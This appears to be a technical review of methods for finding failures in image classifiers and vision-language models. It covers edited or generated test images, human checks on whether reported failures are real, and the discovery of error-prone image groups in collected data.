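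Goldilocks writes a caption and generates a new picture from it instead of editing a photograph, so the balloon's effect shows up only as an average. For ImageNet, it uses only the original photograph's label, and every dragonfly caption starts from the same five words. The dragonfly, its pose, the light and the camera angle can all differ between pictures. If the classifier gets one picture right and the next one wrong, no one can tell whether the teacup or some other difference was responsible.

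Selecting the hardest picture makes this worse. With one picture per caption, the hardest of ten is selected partly because its caption is harmful and partly because the picture happened to come out badly. A poor picture will also be hard for other classifiers, so testing whether the failure transfers to them can't separate the two causes. Generating several pictures from the selected caption, as Wiles and colleagues did, would show whether the caption is responsible.

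### Working down a tree of concepts

Safety engineers often start with a requirement, a rule that the system must obey. In SEFAR, Mozumder and colleagues test whether a model still obeys its requirement after edits that should be irrelevant to it. One requirement for a driving network, taken from the Virginia traffic code, has the precondition that a vehicle is ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres, and the postcondition that the car must not accelerate. An edit is fair only if the precondition still holds afterwards, so the vehicle ahead can be recoloured but not removed.

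The user supplies a tree of concepts. For example, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour. Type then branches into truck, bus and sedan, and colour into black, green and blue. Each branch can have an open slot for concepts the user did not think of.

The search begins near the top of the tree. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, replaces the vehicle ahead and is meant to leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The driving network then outputs an acceleration and a steering angle for each edited image, and the program keeps every pair of images in which the edit made the network accelerate. A vision-language model compares the two images in each pair and lists the differences. Since it may write "blue" for one pair and "dark blue" for another, another program groups descriptions with similar meanings and picks the most common groups.

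Those groups determine the next round, which makes narrower edits to the original images, such as changing only the colour to green. In the driving example, the comparison also identified teal, which was not in the user's tree.

Mozumder and colleagues started each test with 100 images on which the network met the requirement and made ten edits of each. The network violated the requirement in 39.7% of tests with a green vehicle, 11.3% with a blue one and 10.5% with a truck. The same editor repainted the same part of the scene green or blue, so the two rates should have been much closer if traces of editing were the whole cause.

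A green truck caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than green vehicles in general, so the two effects are not simply additive. Another requirement is that a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left. Changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing a traffic-light pole in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the network's vulnerability. But two independent causes with those rates would together produce failures in about 48% of tests, so these results show little sign of amplification.

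The Mars case uses real photographs from NASA rovers and a model that marks different kinds of terrain. The model must detect any big rocks in the scene. Adding a dust storm made it miss them in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures. The dust storm result is useful because the collection has no examples of one. The wind result means less because a still picture can hardly show wind.

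On average across the experiments, 16.3% of tests failed. Separate classifiers judged that the precondition still held in 93.4% of the edited images. If both averages cover the same tests, up to 6.6 of the 16.3 percentage points could come from images in which the rule no longer applied. Mozumder and colleagues examined the worst case, a requirement to accelerate at a green light, and concluded that the classifiers were too strict. They also note that the light was not clearly visible in some of the starting images, which makes those images a doubtful test of the rule.

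The largest failure rates are the hardest to interpret. When the editor changed the whole background, the network broke the leftmost-lane rule in about 90% of tests. Narrower background edits, such as changing only natural features or only buildings, caused far fewer failures. The driving network was trained on images from the CARLA simulator, and the starting images came from generators trained to imitate it. An editor that repaints most of such a scene may also change its style, and the network could fail because of the new style rather than the content of the new background.

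### When an edit shows cause

Prabhu and colleagues describe LANCE's results as causal insights into failures. The argument for calling them causal is that an edit can separate two things that usually occur together. Goyal, Feder and colleagues demonstrated this in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), using classifiers that tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. The classifier's average output differed by 0.21 between red and green bars, but only because red bars were more often horizontal. When the researchers flipped the colour of each bar and changed nothing else, the output stayed the same.

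In a second dataset, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red. The observed difference was now 1.00, and flipping the colours changed the output by 0.58. This classifier did use colour, though less than the observed difference implied. Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

effect of C = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

E is an average over images I, and do(C = 1) means that someone has added the concept to an image rather than selected an image that already contains it.

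The formula gives the right answer only if the edit changes C alone. The researchers could be sure of this for the bars, because a program drew them. For photographs they had to train a generator, and such generators are also affected by entanglement, so one asked for a bicycle may add a car. Using a generator can also hide an effect. On one set of bars, the true change in the classifier's output from flipping the colour was 0.39, but the measured change was only 0.04 when the generator edited the same kind of image.

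#### Side effects of the editor

An edit that changes more than intended can hide a failure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a chest X-ray classifier that did much better on collapsed lungs when a chest drain was visible. To test whether a classifier is detecting the drain instead of the lung, someone could edit out the collapsed lung and leave the drain in place. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tried this in *RadEdit* with LANCE's editing method, which removed the drain as well. A classifier that only detects drains would then correctly answer "no collapsed lung", and the test would miss its fault.

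Their remedy is to mark two areas of the image. The editor must change the first, which covers the collapsed lung, and leave the second, which covers the drain, unchanged. It may adjust the rest slightly to avoid visible seams. A classifier that got 93.3% of ordinary test images right got only 17.9% right on edited images with a drain and no collapsed lung. Editing produced 628 of these images, while the original test set contained just 16.

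The masks also protect the shape of the lungs. Pérez-García and colleagues edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, then used a separate model to outline the lungs. The overlap between the model's outlines and those drawn by people scored 95.5 out of 100 on unedited images, about 80 after LANCE-style edits, and 93.9 after edits with masks. The fluid itself may explain part of the drop, but both methods added the same thing, so the gap between their scores mostly reflects unwanted movement of the lung borders.

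Newer editors still have side effects. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image-Edit, the family of editors that SEFAR uses, tends to alter regions not mentioned in the instruction. In one example, it changed a woman's appearance during an unrelated edit. Prabhu and colleagues saw a similar problem in 2023, when changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender.

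A program can catch some of these errors by comparing the two images. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, ask a vision-language model to explain its answer, then edit the things it cites. They locate the target object, count the pixels that changed inside and outside it, and discard the edit if too few changed inside or too many outside. But they accept edits that change up to 30% of the picture outside the object. Counting pixels also doesn't show whether an unwanted change matters, since an important detail such as a chest drain can cover very little of an X-ray.

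#### Controls for the edit itself

Even a perfectly confined edit leaves traces, such as a slightly smoother patch, and a model might respond to them. Reconstructed photographs and plain synthetic images do not test for this, because neither contains an edit.

Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier, which they had trained to locate both collapsed lungs and drains. If the edited images were bad, it should have failed on them too. It was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and 81.7% of the edited ones, so most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy was due to the classifier rather than the images. The second classifier's 12-point drop could come from flaws in the images or from a milder reliance on drains.

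Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, use a more direct control. They erase a lesion, meaning an area of diseased tissue, by filling it in with an inpainting program, which makes up plausible tissue for the gap. They then go back to the original and use the same program to fill in a patch of the same shape somewhere else, leaving the lesion intact. The question, for example whether the image shows a polyp, stays the same. Their main measure is the share of erased images that the model calls clear, or refers to a doctor, minus the same share for the control images:

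| A model that | Lesion erased | Patch elsewhere filled in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| responds to the lesion | Absent | Present | 1 |
| responds to any trace of editing | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| answers from the question alone | Present | Present | 0 |

The nine commercial vision-language models in the study were right on 83–89% of images with a lesion. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41–62% of cases, and the gap ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. A test on unaltered images alone would not have shown this. Incomplete erasures could explain part of the effect, and specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 they examined. On those 20, however, the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time.

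People testing classifiers on ordinary photographs could use the same control. To find out whether changing a car to a bus makes a classifier miss a seat belt, they could compare that edit with an equally large one that should not matter, such as replacing one car interior with another. As a related check, Goyal and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of something the classifier should ignore. They added a meaningless random concept to images of digits and measured an effect of 0.003. A large effect would have shown that the method was unreliable, but a small one does not prove that its other results are right.

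#### Several edits at once

Unwanted changes build up when an editor works repeatedly on its own output. *ACEdit* (2026) measures this over ten successive edits, using a vision-language model to score from 1 to 5 how well the rest of the picture was preserved. An existing editor scored 3.03, and the paper's improved version scored 3.85. SEFAR avoids the problem by returning to the original images in each round, and Goldilocks by generating every picture afresh.

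Neither approach shows which edit caused a failure. If a classifier recognises the dragonfly by the pond and among the planets but fails once the teacup appears, the teacup may be the cause, it may cause failure only in combination with the planets, or any third object might have had the same effect. Finding out would require several pictures of each of the eight combinations of the three additions. The order of the search also matters, because Goldilocks tries later edits only in combination with the earlier edits it selected.

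#### Answers that do not change

An edit that leaves the answer unchanged does not prove that the model ignores the edited feature. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Without the headlights, "car" is still the right answer, and the tyres and windscreen are enough to support it. They count a failure only if the new answer no longer fits the edited picture or the new explanation still cites the headlights. The models they tested passed between 44% and 60% of the time. They treat a failure as evidence that the explanation does not match the model's behaviour, and take a pass to mean only that this edit revealed no mismatch.

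#### Unedited pairs

The most demanding check is whether the same dependence appears in unedited images. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on erased and control images, and it did very well on that kind of test. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions, and its gap was 0.76, far above that of any of the commercial models. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp. Its gap on these was 0.24, the same as that of the model they had started from.

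## Human checks on whether generated failures are real

If a few edits change the correct answer, as when a cow was reshaped into a horse, the false failures can outnumber the real ones. Suppose a program makes 10,000 random edits, 2% of which change the correct answer, and the model under test is wrong on 1% of the rest. The model makes 98 real errors. It also gives the new, correct answer on the 200 images whose correct answer changed, and the program counts those as errors. Two thirds of the 298 reported failures are then false. A search for high loss may produce an even larger share of false failures, because changing the true label raises the loss as effectively as causing a real error.

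### Five test generators and 220 judges

Riccio and Tonella paid people to judge the output of five published tools. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and ImageNet photographs. Every image was meant to show a 5 in the digit tasks or a pizza in the ImageNet task. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which cannot edit photographs and so produced only the handwritten digits.

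The judges were 220 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They said which digit or object each image showed, or that it showed none. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity. These counts, out of 100 images per tool, follow from their percentages:

| Tool | What it edits | Digits: valid | Digits: valid and still a 5 | House numbers: valid | House numbers: valid and still a 5 |
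|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels (faint noise) | 99 | 98 | 70 | 35 |
| DeepXplore | Pixels (brightness, patches) | 75 | 69 | 52 | 41 |
| Sinvad | A generator's latent vector | 96 | 56 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | A generator's early layers | 93 | 50 | 61 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 96 | 89 | 46 | 4 |

Handwritten digits altered with faint pixel noise almost always remained valid images of the same digit. Sinvad's images were nearly as likely to be valid, but over 40% of the valid ones had become a different digit. However, pixel noise produces little that is new because it only slightly alters existing images, while a latent search can produce a digit that nobody has written.

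DeepXplore is less safe because it makes larger edits. Its brightness edit sometimes turned the whole image almost white or black. Neither pixel tool limits the total change, so small edits can add up to a large one.

On house numbers, only 6 of Sinvad's 67 valid images, or 9%, still showed a 5. DLFuzz, which adds pixel noise, kept the label in only half of its valid images. People may have misread some images because the photographs are 32 pixels square and sometimes include neighbouring digits. Riccio and Tonella did not measure how often people misread unedited house numbers, so the effect of the edits alone is uncertain.

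For pizzas, the judges agreed on only half of Sinvad's 20 images, and five were both valid and still pizzas. All 20 images from Feature Perturbations were valid and still pizzas. Riccio and Tonella think the likely reason is that Feature Perturbations, unlike Sinvad, keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen during training. Twenty images per tool, all of one food, are too few to confirm this explanation.

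### Programs that check validity

Checking by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The network is trained on the same images as the classifier. It should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a validator rejects any image with a large rebuilding error.

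To set its threshold, SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and picks the value that would reject a chosen share of normal images, 0.01% in this study. DAIV also needs a set of definitely invalid images, and picks the threshold that best separates them from the training images.

On average, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time. But a program that approved every image would have done at least as well. Averaged over the tools, it would have agreed with people on 96% of digits, 81% of house numbers and 87% of ImageNet pictures. SelfOracle, the better of the two validators, agreed with them on 83%, 76% and 87%. Both validators approved all 19 digit images that people judged invalid.

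On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture as valid, including some that people said showed no real object. ImageNet photographs contain so many edges, textures and patches of colour that a network trained on them can rebuild almost any picture, even a meaningless jumble of parts. DAIV's set of invalid images consisted of celebrity faces, and the network rebuilt many of those well too, so no threshold separated the invalid set from the valid one.

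Both validators measure resemblance to the training images, which is a poor guide to what an image shows, and neither checks whether the label is still correct. DeepJanus generated its house numbers in black and white, whereas the training set contains colour photographs. SelfOracle rejected all 46 of the DeepJanus images that people judged valid and accepted only one, which people had judged invalid.

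Newer validators use more information. Ghobari and colleagues combine several measures of image similarity and ask people to label selected examples, which improved average accuracy by at least 12.9% over earlier methods. *SafeFix* (2025) keeps an edited image only if two vision-language models both classify it as still showing the original object. This addresses label preservation, but such a filter can discard real failures, because a checking model with the same weakness as the model under test will reject exactly the images that the tester wants. *XMutant* (2025) still uses SelfOracle for images, alongside human judges who assess validity and label preservation, and uses ChatGPT to check edited film reviews.

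### One search with three kinds of generator

Riccio and Tonella compared finished tools, which differ in their search methods as well as their edits. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used one search method with three kinds of generator: a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (the family that includes StyleGAN), and a diffusion model. The search tries to minimise

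fitness(x) = p(expected label) − the highest p among the other labels

where p is the classifier's probability for a label. If the classifier gives "teddy bear" 0.70 and its closest rival 0.20, the fitness is 0.50. At 0.45 and 0.48 it is −0.03, and a negative value counts as a failure. The search works as follows:

1. The generator makes a picture from a starting latent vector. The search continues only if the classifier gets this picture right.
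2. The program makes 25 copies of the vector and adds a little random noise to each.
3. It generates the 25 pictures and scores them. If any score is negative, it reports the picture with the lowest score and stops.
4. Otherwise it keeps the ten best vectors and replaces the others. Each new vector joins the first part of one survivor to the last part of another, with fresh noise added.
5. If the best score has not improved, the program doubles the noise. It gives up after 250 rounds.

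The program also keeps every number in the vectors within the range seen in training. But the formula doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so it doesn't penalize edits that change the correct label.

Maryam and colleagues had 364 people judge the results, two per picture. The table gives the share of reported failures that both judges found valid and that kept the expected label, for the smaller of two noise settings:

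| Task | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 6 of 44 (14%) |
| House numbers | 7 of 33 (21%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 32 (16%) | 4 of 46 (9%) | 29 of 78 (37%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 39 of 86 (45%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 21 of 25 (84%) | 36 of 87 (41%) | 65 of 71 (92%) |

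Altogether, people confirmed 271 of 715 reported failures, or 38%. The rest include pictures on which the judges disagreed, so not all of them are false.

Counting only confirmed failures can change which tool looks best. On handwritten digits, human checkers confirmed six of the diffusion model's 44 reported failures and five of the adversarial network's eight. Even for a single generator, a validity rate measured on one class is weak evidence about another. The diffusion model's failures were nearly all real for pizzas and mostly unconfirmed for teddy bears, although both classes come from ImageNet.

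Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps do more damage. With ten times the starting noise, the share of the diffusion model's generated failures that people confirmed as real rose from 45% to 53% for teddy bears but fell from 23% to 4% for house numbers.

Two studies from 2026 found similar problems. Weissl and colleagues asked people whether misclassified ImageNet-style pictures still showed the original object. People said yes in 79% of judgements on pictures from the study's own gradient search, 46% for GIFTbench (a diffusion-based genetic search) and 29% for Mimicry. The study had only 20 usable responses, and agreement between the judges was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GIFTbench covered only two of the ten classes, so its 46% comes from four pictures.

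The other study tested a way to make a latent search safer. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, moved each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄ before using it:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ at 1 the vector does not move, and with ψ at 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Pictures made from vectors near the average tend to be more typical. At each setting, the researchers collected 25 digit pictures that had passed an automatic screen based on the classifier's confidence and on similarity to the starting picture. People accepted 11 of the 25 (44%) without the adjustment and 20 (80%) with ψ at 0.6. The average visual distance between accepted pictures fell from 0.194 to 0.152, so the adjustment reduced variety as well as false failures.

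### Checks on caption-based edits

LANCE and Goldilocks, which make their images from altered captions, both include human studies. For LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues showed 15 people a random sample of 50 edited images, ten for each type of edit, and asked whether the original label was still plausible. On average, they said yes for 95% of the images. The figure was highest for changes of adjective, at 99%, and lowest for changes of background or medium, at 93%.

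LANCE lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only four to eight points, so a 5% rate of mislabelled images could account for much of the drop. In the worst case, a classifier would otherwise have got its usual share of these images right but is marked wrong on all of them. Mislabelling would then account for 4.0 points (5% of 79.86%) of ResNet-50's 5.9-point drop and all of ConvNeXt's 4.2-point drop. The 5% figure is a rough estimate from only 50 images. The control images, which the generator reconstructed from unchanged captions, cannot rule out this worst case, because no edit had put their labels at risk.

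The sample also came from all the edited images, not only the misclassified ones, so the share of mislabelled images could be much higher among the reported failures. ResNet-50 misclassified 26% of LANCE's images. If these included every mislabelled image, about a fifth of its recorded errors would be false. The same caution applies to *DILLEMA* (2025), another caption-based method, whose images Mechanical Turk workers judged valid and realistic with high agreement.

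Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 captions by hand and found that LANCE's caption filter rarely missed an edit that would change the label. One edit it missed replaced a typewriter with a painting in a picture labelled "space bar". They also looked through all 781 images in their test set for offensive content, so checking every label would have been practical too.

#### What the Goldilocks detector misses

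Sivakumar and colleagues tested the object detector that screens Goldilocks pictures by comparing it with seven people, who each judged about 100 pictures. The people and the detector agreed on 521 of the 699 pictures. The detector passed 79 pictures that did not contain the object and rejected 99 that did.

Sivakumar and colleagues summarise this with a figure of 84%, which they call recall in the main text and precision in a caption. Precision is the share of passed pictures that really contain the object. Recall is the share of pictures containing the object that the detector passes. To calculate either, one has to know how many of the 521 agreements were passes, which the paper does not state. The number can be worked out from each reading of the 84%:

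| | If 84% is precision | If 84% is recall |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, detector passes | about 415 | about 520 |
| Object absent, detector rejects | about 106 | about 1 |
| The other measure | recall 81% | precision 87% |
| Passed pictures that lack the object | 16% | 13% |

The first reading is more plausible, because under the second the detector would have caught almost none of the pictures without the object, making it useless as a filter. Under either reading, 13–16% of the pictures it passes do not show the labeled object. The 99 wrong rejections also matter, because a picture in which a detector cannot find the dragonfly may be the kind of hard case a stress test should include.

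Only one person judged each picture, so there is no measure of how often people would disagree. The answer options included "both", for pictures that contain both the labelled object and the object the model named. Counting those answers separately would have shown how many failures were of this kind, like the dog sled that a classifier called a schnauzer.

#### Selection for high loss

The 699 pictures were a uniform sample, but Goldilocks keeps only the picture with the highest loss in each round. A picture without a dragonfly will usually have a high loss for "dragonfly". Suppose eight pictures pass the detector in one round, and each has a 13–16% chance of lacking the object. If the errors are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one picture lacks it, and that picture is a strong candidate for selection.

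The classifiers' accuracy limits how many of the selected pictures can have lacked the object. A classifier will rarely name an object that is not in the picture, and average accuracy after the first round was still 74–77%, so at most about a quarter of the pictures can have lacked the object at that stage. After the third round, accuracy was 24–32%, so the limit is much looser. If half of those pictures lacked the object, a classifier with 28% overall accuracy would be getting 56% of the valid pictures right.

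Selection has therefore probably raised the share of invalid pictures above 13–16%, but nobody has measured the increase. A few hundred human judgements of the selected pictures would be enough to measure it, and Sivakumar and colleagues collected that many for the uniform sample.

### Why better models yield more false failures

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, ran DeepJanus on two versions of the same digit classifier, a strong one that was right on 99.11% of ordinary test images and a weak one that was right on 84.34%. People read 90 failing images from each. They saw a different digit from the expected one in 21 of the strong classifier's images (23%) and eight of the weak one's (9%). Even when they saw the expected digit, they were less sure of their answers for the strong classifier's images than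 for the weak one's.

Most of the failures found for a simulated lane-keeping car were also invalid. Riccio and Tonella called a road invalid if its bends were tighter than American design guidelines allow. DeepJanus reported 229 roads on which the weaker driving network left its lane, and 173 of them (76%) were invalid. For the stronger network, 141 of 142 were invalid. The one valid road exceeded the minimum radius by less than five inches.

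As a model improves, a larger share of its reported failures are false, because it produces fewer real failures while the number of false ones stays the same. In the example of 10,000 edits, a model that is wrong on 15% of the label-preserving edits produces 1,470 real failures and 200 false ones, so 12% of its reported failures are false. A model that is wrong on only 1% produces 98 real failures and the same 200 false ones, so 67% are false. A perfect model would still have 200 reported failures, all of them false.

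Raw failure counts therefore understate progress. Reported failures fall by a factor of 5.6 from the weaker model to the stronger one, while real failures fall by a factor of 15. A tester would also have to check more reported failures to collect 100 real ones, about 304 from the stronger model compared with about 114 from the weaker.

Riccio and Tonella treat a high share of invalid failures as a good sign, because it suggests that the system fails only on inputs it was never meant to handle. That is reasonable when the same generator has found many valid failures in a weaker system, as DeepJanus did with the driving network. Without such a comparison, the high share may instead mean that the generator is bad at producing valid inputs. Labelling errors also limit what a test can measure. If 5% of the edited images have the wrong label, the test cannot reliably distinguish a model that fails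 on 2% of valid images from one that fails on 1%, unless people first remove the mislabelled images.

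## Groups of errors found in collected images

A tester can also run the model on a labelled collection of real, unedited photographs and sort its errors into groups. There is then no need to check whether an edit changed the correct answer. The errors are hard to describe, however, because most collections record a label for each photograph but not its background, lighting or other contents. A program has to supply that information before it can find what the errors have in common. It can cluster the images and then look for words that fit each cluster, or attach words to every image and then look for combinations of words that are associated with errors.

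### Clusters and directions

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, begin by turning every image into a vector, called an embedding, usually with CLIP or a similar model. Clustering the embeddings alone would group images by appearance, whether or not the model got them right. Domino therefore clusters three things together: the embedding, the correct label and the model's answer. It looks for the clusters that maximise

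Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

- Sⱼ is cluster j, and P(Sⱼ) is its share of the collection.
- zᵢ is the embedding of image i. Within a cluster, the embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution.
- yᵢ is the correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's answer.
- γ sets how much the label and the answer count compared with appearance. At zero, the program ignores errors. At a very high value, it puts all cows that the model called sheep together, whatever the pictures look like.

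To name a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose vector best matches the difference. For a cluster of misclassified cows on beaches, the subtraction removes what all cows share and may leave a vector that represents the beach.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 cases made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a known group of examples on which the model did badly, because the group was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or lacked a property that usually went with the label. Domino identified the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the group's correct name first in 35–41% of cases, depending on the kind of group.

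On photographs where the fault was a misleading correlation, a much simpler program that only sorted images by their correct label and the model's answer beat Domino's clustering. For example, if a bird detector relies on the sky, most of its false alarms will be pictures of empty sky, so sorting by type of error may be enough to isolate them.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction instead of clusters. For each class, their program works as follows:

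1. It takes images of the class that the model did not train on and embeds them with CLIP.
2. It trains a linear classifier to predict, from the embedding alone, whether the model gets the image right. This gives a flat boundary between easy and hard images.
3. It takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which runs from easy images to hard ones.
4. It scores captions along that direction. From the vector for "a photo of a white cat on grass" it subtracts the vector for "a photo of a cat", then measures how far the difference points towards the hard side.

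For one classifier of small photographs, white cats on grass came out as hard to classify and brown cats as easy. To create a test with a known fault, Jain and colleagues trained an age classifier mostly on older men and younger women. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those that a linear classifier flagged as likely errors.

A flat boundary can't curve to enclose scattered errors, so if it predicts errors well on held-out images, those errors probably share something. But each class gets only one direction, so if a classifier misses cats both in snow and at night, that direction may describe neither problem well.

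### Tags first

Rezaei and colleagues argue that both approaches are flawed because distance between embeddings is a poor guide to what images have in common. They tested this on CelebA, where people have marked 40 attributes for each face. Pairs of faces sharing at least five attributes were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time, and pairs sharing at least seven were farther apart 25% of the time. These figures would be near zero if distance followed the attributes, and 50% if the two were unrelated. A cluster of nearby faces will therefore include many that lack the property behind the errors. This evidence concerns only distance, however, and Domino also uses labels and answers, which should remove some of the unrelated images.

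PRIME starts from each image's tags and reports only combinations in which every tag contributes to the errors. One classifier was right on 86.23% of ape photographs but on only 41.88% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". On new photographs of apes, it was right on 41.18% of those with all three tags, 55–56% of those with any two, and 69–73% of those with any one. On 88,400 photographs of 17 kinds of animal, the search took less than five minutes and reported 132 groups.

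A list of tags does not record how the things in a picture are related. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "white" may refer to the fox or to something behind it.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, add more structure. A GPT model lists attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as pose, clutter and sharpness, and gives each image one tag per attribute. It finds some of these attributes by comparing pairs of images from the collection. The number of combinations grows so fast that the program needs a shortcut:

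1. It counts the images with each single tag and drops any tag with fewer than ten.
2. It joins pairs of surviving groups that differ in only one attribute, which makes groups with one more tag.
3. It drops the new groups with fewer than ten images, and repeats the joining for as many attributes as the user wants.
4. It removes any group on which the model does better than on a larger group containing it, and reports those that score more than 0.2 below the model's overall performance.

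The search can safely drop small groups early because adding a tag can never increase the number of images in a group. It can't safely drop groups early based on accuracy, because adding a tag can raise or lower it. For combinations of four attributes, the search ran about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

Chen and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of the groups across models. The overlap averaged 86% for four object detectors but only 31% for three bear classifiers. They conclude that some scenes are hard for any detector, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. Noise may explain part of the difference, because one changed answer in a group of ten images moves a classifier's accuracy by ten percentage points, whereas the score for a detector's boxes varies smoothly.

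### Chance findings among thousands of groups

HiBug2 reported between 384 and 1,086 groups for each of the bear classifiers. For the smallest of four models that locate people's joints, it reported 11,357. That is too many for a person to read, and some may be due to chance in which images were collected.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of every kind of image, and a tester reports any group of images on which its accuracy is below 60%. A group of ten images has a 3.3% chance of containing the five or more errors needed to be reported. Among 10,000 such groups, the tester would wrongly report about 330. With 50 images in each group, the chance falls to about 0.03%, and the tester would wrongly report only about three of the 10,000.

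Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) gives the example that 100 tests of false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level will produce about five apparent discoveries. Groups of images also overlap, so the same few photographs that the system got wrong by chance can appear in dozens of groups and look like repeated evidence of a failure. The worst groups on a long list also tend to look worse than they are, because the search selected them partly for errors that occurred by chance.

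*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) describes two standards for a correction. The stricter one limits the chance of reporting even one false group. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 10,000 groups, each group's probability must be below 0.000005. In the example above, a group of ten images would need at least nine errors to pass, and the test would miss most real weaknesses. The looser standard limits the expected share of false groups among those reported, which suits a developer who can accept a few false leads.

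Both kinds of correction can be awkward in an open-ended search. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) points out that common procedures need the number of tests in advance or become too strict as that number grows. Its tool, Slice Finder, uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false findings, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery.

Testing on new images is a more direct check. The accuracy on black apes hanging from branches hardly changed between the original photographs and the new ones, so that group is very unlikely to be due to chance. Rezaei and colleagues also found that when they required more images per group and a larger drop in accuracy, they found fewer groups, but those groups held up better on new images.

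### A person in the loop

A strong model may leave too few errors to cluster at all. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, therefore search far outside the test set. Their tool, AdaVision, lets a person look for failures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web:

1. The user describes a topic, such as "stop sign".
2. CLIP retrieves images that match the description, and the model under test processes them.
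3. The user marks a few results as passes, failures or off topic.
4. The program mixes the embeddings of up to three marked images, preferably failures, with that of the description, and retrieves images close to the mixture. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks put likely failures at the top.
5. The user narrows the description to fit the failures, perhaps to "stop sign partly covered by snow", and repeats the process. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics, using those that have already produced many failures.

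Forty people with graduate training in machine learning or a related field tried the tool on a classifier, a commercial object detector and a captioning model. They also used a reduced version without the adaptive retrieval, the automatic marking or the suggested topics, and had 15 to 20 minutes with each version. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool, and 12 of them found at least two distinct failure groups with it, compared with one person using the reduced version. The classifier, for example, reported microwaves on kitchen counters that had none. Gao and colleagues told users to accept any answer that named an object in the picture, which rules out doubtful failures such as a classifier calling a dog sled a schnauzer.

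They then compared AdaVision's topics with Domino's for six kinds of object, with five topics from each method per object. For every topic they retrieved new images and labelled the first 50 that fitted the description. Domino appears twice because they tried two ways of writing its captions:

| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the object | 1.33% | 15.7% |
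| Domino, first caption method | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, second caption method | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

AdaVision's topics had failure rates two to four times as high as Domino's. Users had found these topics while testing the ViT-H/14, a much stronger classifier than the ResNet-50, so the topics also transferred to the ResNet-50. The comparison favors Domino by leaving out its worst descriptions. One of its caption methods produced nonsense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", or missed the object in 61.6% of cases, and the other did so in 33.3%.

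But the two methods had different resources. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and the ViT-H/14 misclassified 11.47% of them, which left Domino about six errors per object. AdaVision had billions of images and a person's time, and for two of the six objects that person was one of the paper's authors. The results therefore show the combined value of more images and human judgement more than they show which clustering or retrieval method is better.

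### Written hypotheses and image regions

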